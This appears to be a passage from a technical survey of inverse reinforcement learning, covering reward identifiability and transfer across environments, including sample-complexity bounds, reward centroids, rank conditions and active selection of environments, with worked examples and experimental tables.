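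A state-only reward may not be enough on its own. Another method, which learned from whole trajectories, scored about as badly with a state-only reward as without one, because it struggled to learn the original tasks. The restriction can also lower scores when the environment stays the same. On the running robot HalfCheetah, Fu and colleagues' method scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 without that restriction.

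### Guarantees from similar environments

If the target environment resembles the source, a learner may be able to estimate its rewards well enough without ruling out actions. To measure the resemblance, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, divide how often a policy that does well in the target visits each state-action pair at each step by how often the recordings visit the same pair in the source. The largest of these ratios, C, measures how hard the transfer is. If the robot needs a certain move on half of its trips in the target, but the move occurs in only 5% of the source recordings, C is at least 10. If the move never occurs in the source, C is infinite.

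The learner has recordings of state transitions and the demonstrator's actions in the visited states. It estimates the transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty from the reward of every pair it has rarely seen. With high probability the estimated rewards are then never too high, so the planner is not drawn to places where the data are thin. For small ε, the number of recordings needed for an error of ε is at most of order

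H⁴SAC log N / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here A is the number of actions, and log N, which measures how many rewards the learner must estimate at once, is at most about S. The theory also assumes either that the demonstrator never takes an action with a tiny but positive probability, or that the data say directly whether each recorded action is one the demonstrator might take. If the learner can explore the source and question the demonstrator there, C depends on the best exploration policy instead of a fixed set of recordings. The paper has no experiments.

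This result covers only estimation error. Zhao and colleagues compare each estimated reward with the exact reward it is meant to approximate, for every reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour, including the shaped reward in the two-action example. With enough recordings, the learner would estimate the bonus of 9 very accurately, but the planner would still choose L. For transfer between two demonstrators' problems, Zhao and colleagues assume that every reward that explains the first demonstrator's behaviour also explains the second's.

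### Planning with the average reward

A planner has to choose a policy even when several rewards explain the behaviour. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (September 2025), Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy with the smallest average loss over those rewards. Because total reward is additive, this is the policy that does best for the average reward, or centroid, and an ordinary planner can find it.

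The full set of rewards is unbounded, so the average depends on which ones are included. If every consistent reward between −1 and 1 is included, more of them may favour one policy than another, even before anyone has seen a demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit state values and how much worse any action can be than the best one. They choose the limits so that each deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of the rewards. This balance holds in the source environment but may not hold in the target.

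The centroid then has a simple formula for each model of the demonstrator:

| Demonstrator | Average reward for action a in state s, after rescaling |
|---|---|
| optimal and deterministic | 1 if the demonstrator takes a there, 0 if it takes another action, 1/A if it never visits s |
| maximum causal entropy | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann | log of π(a\|s) divided by the probability of the most likely action in s |

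The last two formulas require the demonstrator to visit every state. In the two-action example, the centroid for an optimal demonstrator gives 1 to R and 0 to L. Rewards that give L a bonus fit the behaviour as well as rewards that give it an equal penalty, so they cancel out. The planner keeps choosing R when L leads to Y, provided nothing else favours Y.

For a deterministic demonstrator, the recordings only have to include every state the demonstrator visits, so the 131 recordings calculated earlier for 40 such states would be enough. A random demonstrator requires far more recordings under the bound, because the learner must also estimate its action probabilities. Suppose a 9 × 9 grid allows four moves, the rarest cell appears on 5% of trips, and the rarest action has a probability of 5%. The bound for getting every average reward within 0.1, with 95% confidence, is then about 66 million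 recordings.

#### When the arrows are reversed

Lazzati and Metelli illustrated the method on a 10 × 10 grid with five actions (four arrows and "stay"). One demonstrator went right for a few steps and then stopped. The centroid rewards pressing "right" in the cells along that path and staying in the last one. In the new environment, each arrow moves the robot the opposite way, so pressing "right" moves it left.

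Suppose the path was four moves long and the imitator starts where the demonstrator did, with room on its left. It can press "left" four times for no reward and then earn 1 per step by staying in the final cell. Or it can repeat two moves: pressing "right", which earns 1 and takes it off the path, and coming back, which earns 0.2.

| Discount factor in the new environment | Go to the final cell | Keep replaying the first action |
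|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 16.3 | 12.2 |

A patient robot therefore goes to the cell the demonstrator reached, while an impatient one repeats the demonstrator's action. Repeating the action is a mistake if the demonstrator cared about the cell rather than the button, but the recordings don't show which one mattered.

In the simulations, the centroid's policy was quite similar to one whose visits to state-action pairs were as close as possible to the demonstrator's. The simulations did not measure success under a true reward, so they don't show how well averaging works. Fu and colleagues had already considered log π(a|s) as a reward and warned that it could encourage the robot just to mimic the old policy. In their maze the goal was a place, and a learner that assumed this did much better than one that allowed rewards for actions. Averaging makes most sense when there are no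 grounds for that assumption.

### The same objective in two environments

Data from a second environment can resolve ambiguity that no amount of data from the first could. Suppose we swap the two destinations, so that L leads to Z and R leads to X, and watch the same demonstrator. Under the shaped reward, L is now worth 9 and R is worth 1 − 9 = −8, so the demonstrator should choose L. It still chooses R, which rules out the shaped reward.

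Rolland and colleagues worked out a general condition for when two environments are enough. They assume that demonstrators follow the maximum-entropy model and that the learner knows their policies exactly. One such demonstrator's policy determines the reward except for one unknown number per state, the state's value. On a 9 × 9 grid with four moves, the reward consists of 324 numbers, and there are 81 unknown state values. A second demonstrator with the same reward adds 81 more unknown values, but both sets of values must produce the same 324 rewards.

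These requirements form a set of linear equations with 2S unknowns. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the equations has rank 2S − 1, or 161 on this grid. The unknown constant doesn't affect the best policy, because it adds the same amount to every reward. Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other, under the same condition that makes a state-only reward identifiable from one demonstrator.

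Some ambiguity about the reward remains, however many environments the learner observes. If the state includes the weather, which the robot can't influence, a bonus for sunshine never affects the robot's behaviour, so the learner can't tell whether the bonus exists. This matters only if a later robot can influence something the first one could not. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, under which every reward that fits two demonstrators leads to the optimal policy in a particular third environment, even though the reward remains uncertain.

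#### Environments that are barely different

The rank test is pass or fail, and a pass can be almost useless when the learner has recordings instead of exact policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour originally built their two-state world to show this. They add a second environment in which the robot goes to state 0 with a probability of 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero, but when β is small, the reward with the wrong sign still explains both demonstrators almost perfectly.

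With β = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the demonstrator should take that action 49.8% of the time if the reward in state 1 is 1, and 50.2% of the time if it is −1. Distinguishing these rates with 95% confidence takes roughly 130,000 choices in state 0. With β = 0.1, about 1,300 are enough. More demonstrations can therefore resolve the ambiguity if the environments differ at all, but making the difference ten times larger reduces the number of choices needed by 99%.

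Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test with a graded measure. In each environment, the shaping changes that leave behaviour the same form a flat subspace, like a plane through a point. The angles between two environments' subspaces measure how nearly they overlap. If they overlap little apart from the constant shift, a reward that nearly explains both demonstrators transfers to any transition probabilities. With one demonstrator, their guarantee covers only small changes in the transitions.

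The theory requires that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability and that the demonstrators take every action at least some of the time. Imperfect demonstrators add a separate error. With a reliable planner, the learning algorithm needs on the order of K²/ε² steps to find a reward for which all K demonstrators are within ε of optimal. The researchers also checked the results on a gridworld.

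### Choosing which environment to observe

Recording a demonstrator is often expensive, and changing the environment may cost much less. For example, a robotics laboratory can vary an object's weight or friction much more easily than it can hire another operator. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Villin and colleagues let the learner pick the next environment from a fixed list.

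The learner first observes the demonstrator in each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then predicts, for each environment, how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour would respond to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and requests the next recording from the environment where the response would be largest. If a part of the reward has no effect on behaviour in an environment, as with reward shaping, recordings from that environment carry no information about that part.

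The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator is optimal under the maximum-entropy model, with a known level of randomness. After the first phase, the loss in a new environment is at most of order

d\*d / N + bias,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here N is the total number of recordings, d is the number of independent parts of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and d\* is a similar number that also allows for noise in the recordings. The first term is estimation error, and doubling the recordings halves it. The bias comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but affect behaviour in none of the listed ones. More recordings leave it unchanged, and only a more varied list can reduce it. For an environment on the list, the bias is zero.

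The number of environments affects only the first phase. If the learner kept taking the environments in turn, their number would replace d in the guarantee, because the learner would keep recording in environments where it had nothing left to learn.

#### Random worlds

Villin and colleagues generated two kinds of sets, each containing ten environments with 20 states and five actions. In one kind, every pair of environments differed to a similar degree, while in the other, some were nearly alike and others very different. Every learner received 100 recordings. The researchers then tested the results in 1,000 new environments and noted the worst loss, averaged over 20 repetitions.

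| Learner | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses environments, no first phase | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Chooses environments after a first phase | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Takes environments in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Infers a reward from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Clones behaviour from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

In the evenly varied set, variety made the largest difference. Observing ten environments instead of one cut the loss from 0.182 to about 0.03. If roughly 0.03 of the single-environment learner's loss was also estimation error, another 100 recordings from the same environment would have removed only about 0.015. Choosing the order carefully hardly mattered in this set, because all ten environments were worth visiting. It helped much more in the unevenly varied set, where taking turns wasted recordings on nearly identical environments.

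The last two rows go against the usual argument for inferring rewards. With recordings from a single environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than a cloned policy in both kinds of set. A planner will exploit a wrongly inferred bonus wherever the new transitions allow it, whereas a cloned policy repeats the old actions. The inferred reward transferred better than the cloned policy only when the recordings came from several environments. When all ten environments revealed the same information about the reward, every method performed about equally well on them.

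The experiments also suggest that the first phase is too conservative, since the learner that skipped it did at least as well. The phase's theoretical length depends on the unknown reward, so the researchers set it to a third of the recordings. They have tested the method only on small environments whose states can all be listed. The method also has to compute a separate policy for every environment it uses, which takes a lot of computation when there are many.

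#### Mazes without a solution

In a second experiment, the list contained 100 random 49-cell mazes, each with three goals that gave different rewards. The learner that skipped the first phase needed 20 recordings to reach the same loss as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls cut off all three goals. With no goal to reach, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach gave the same reward. A recording of a successful trip shows that the goal is worth reaching, but not whether some of the cells along the way also gave rewards.
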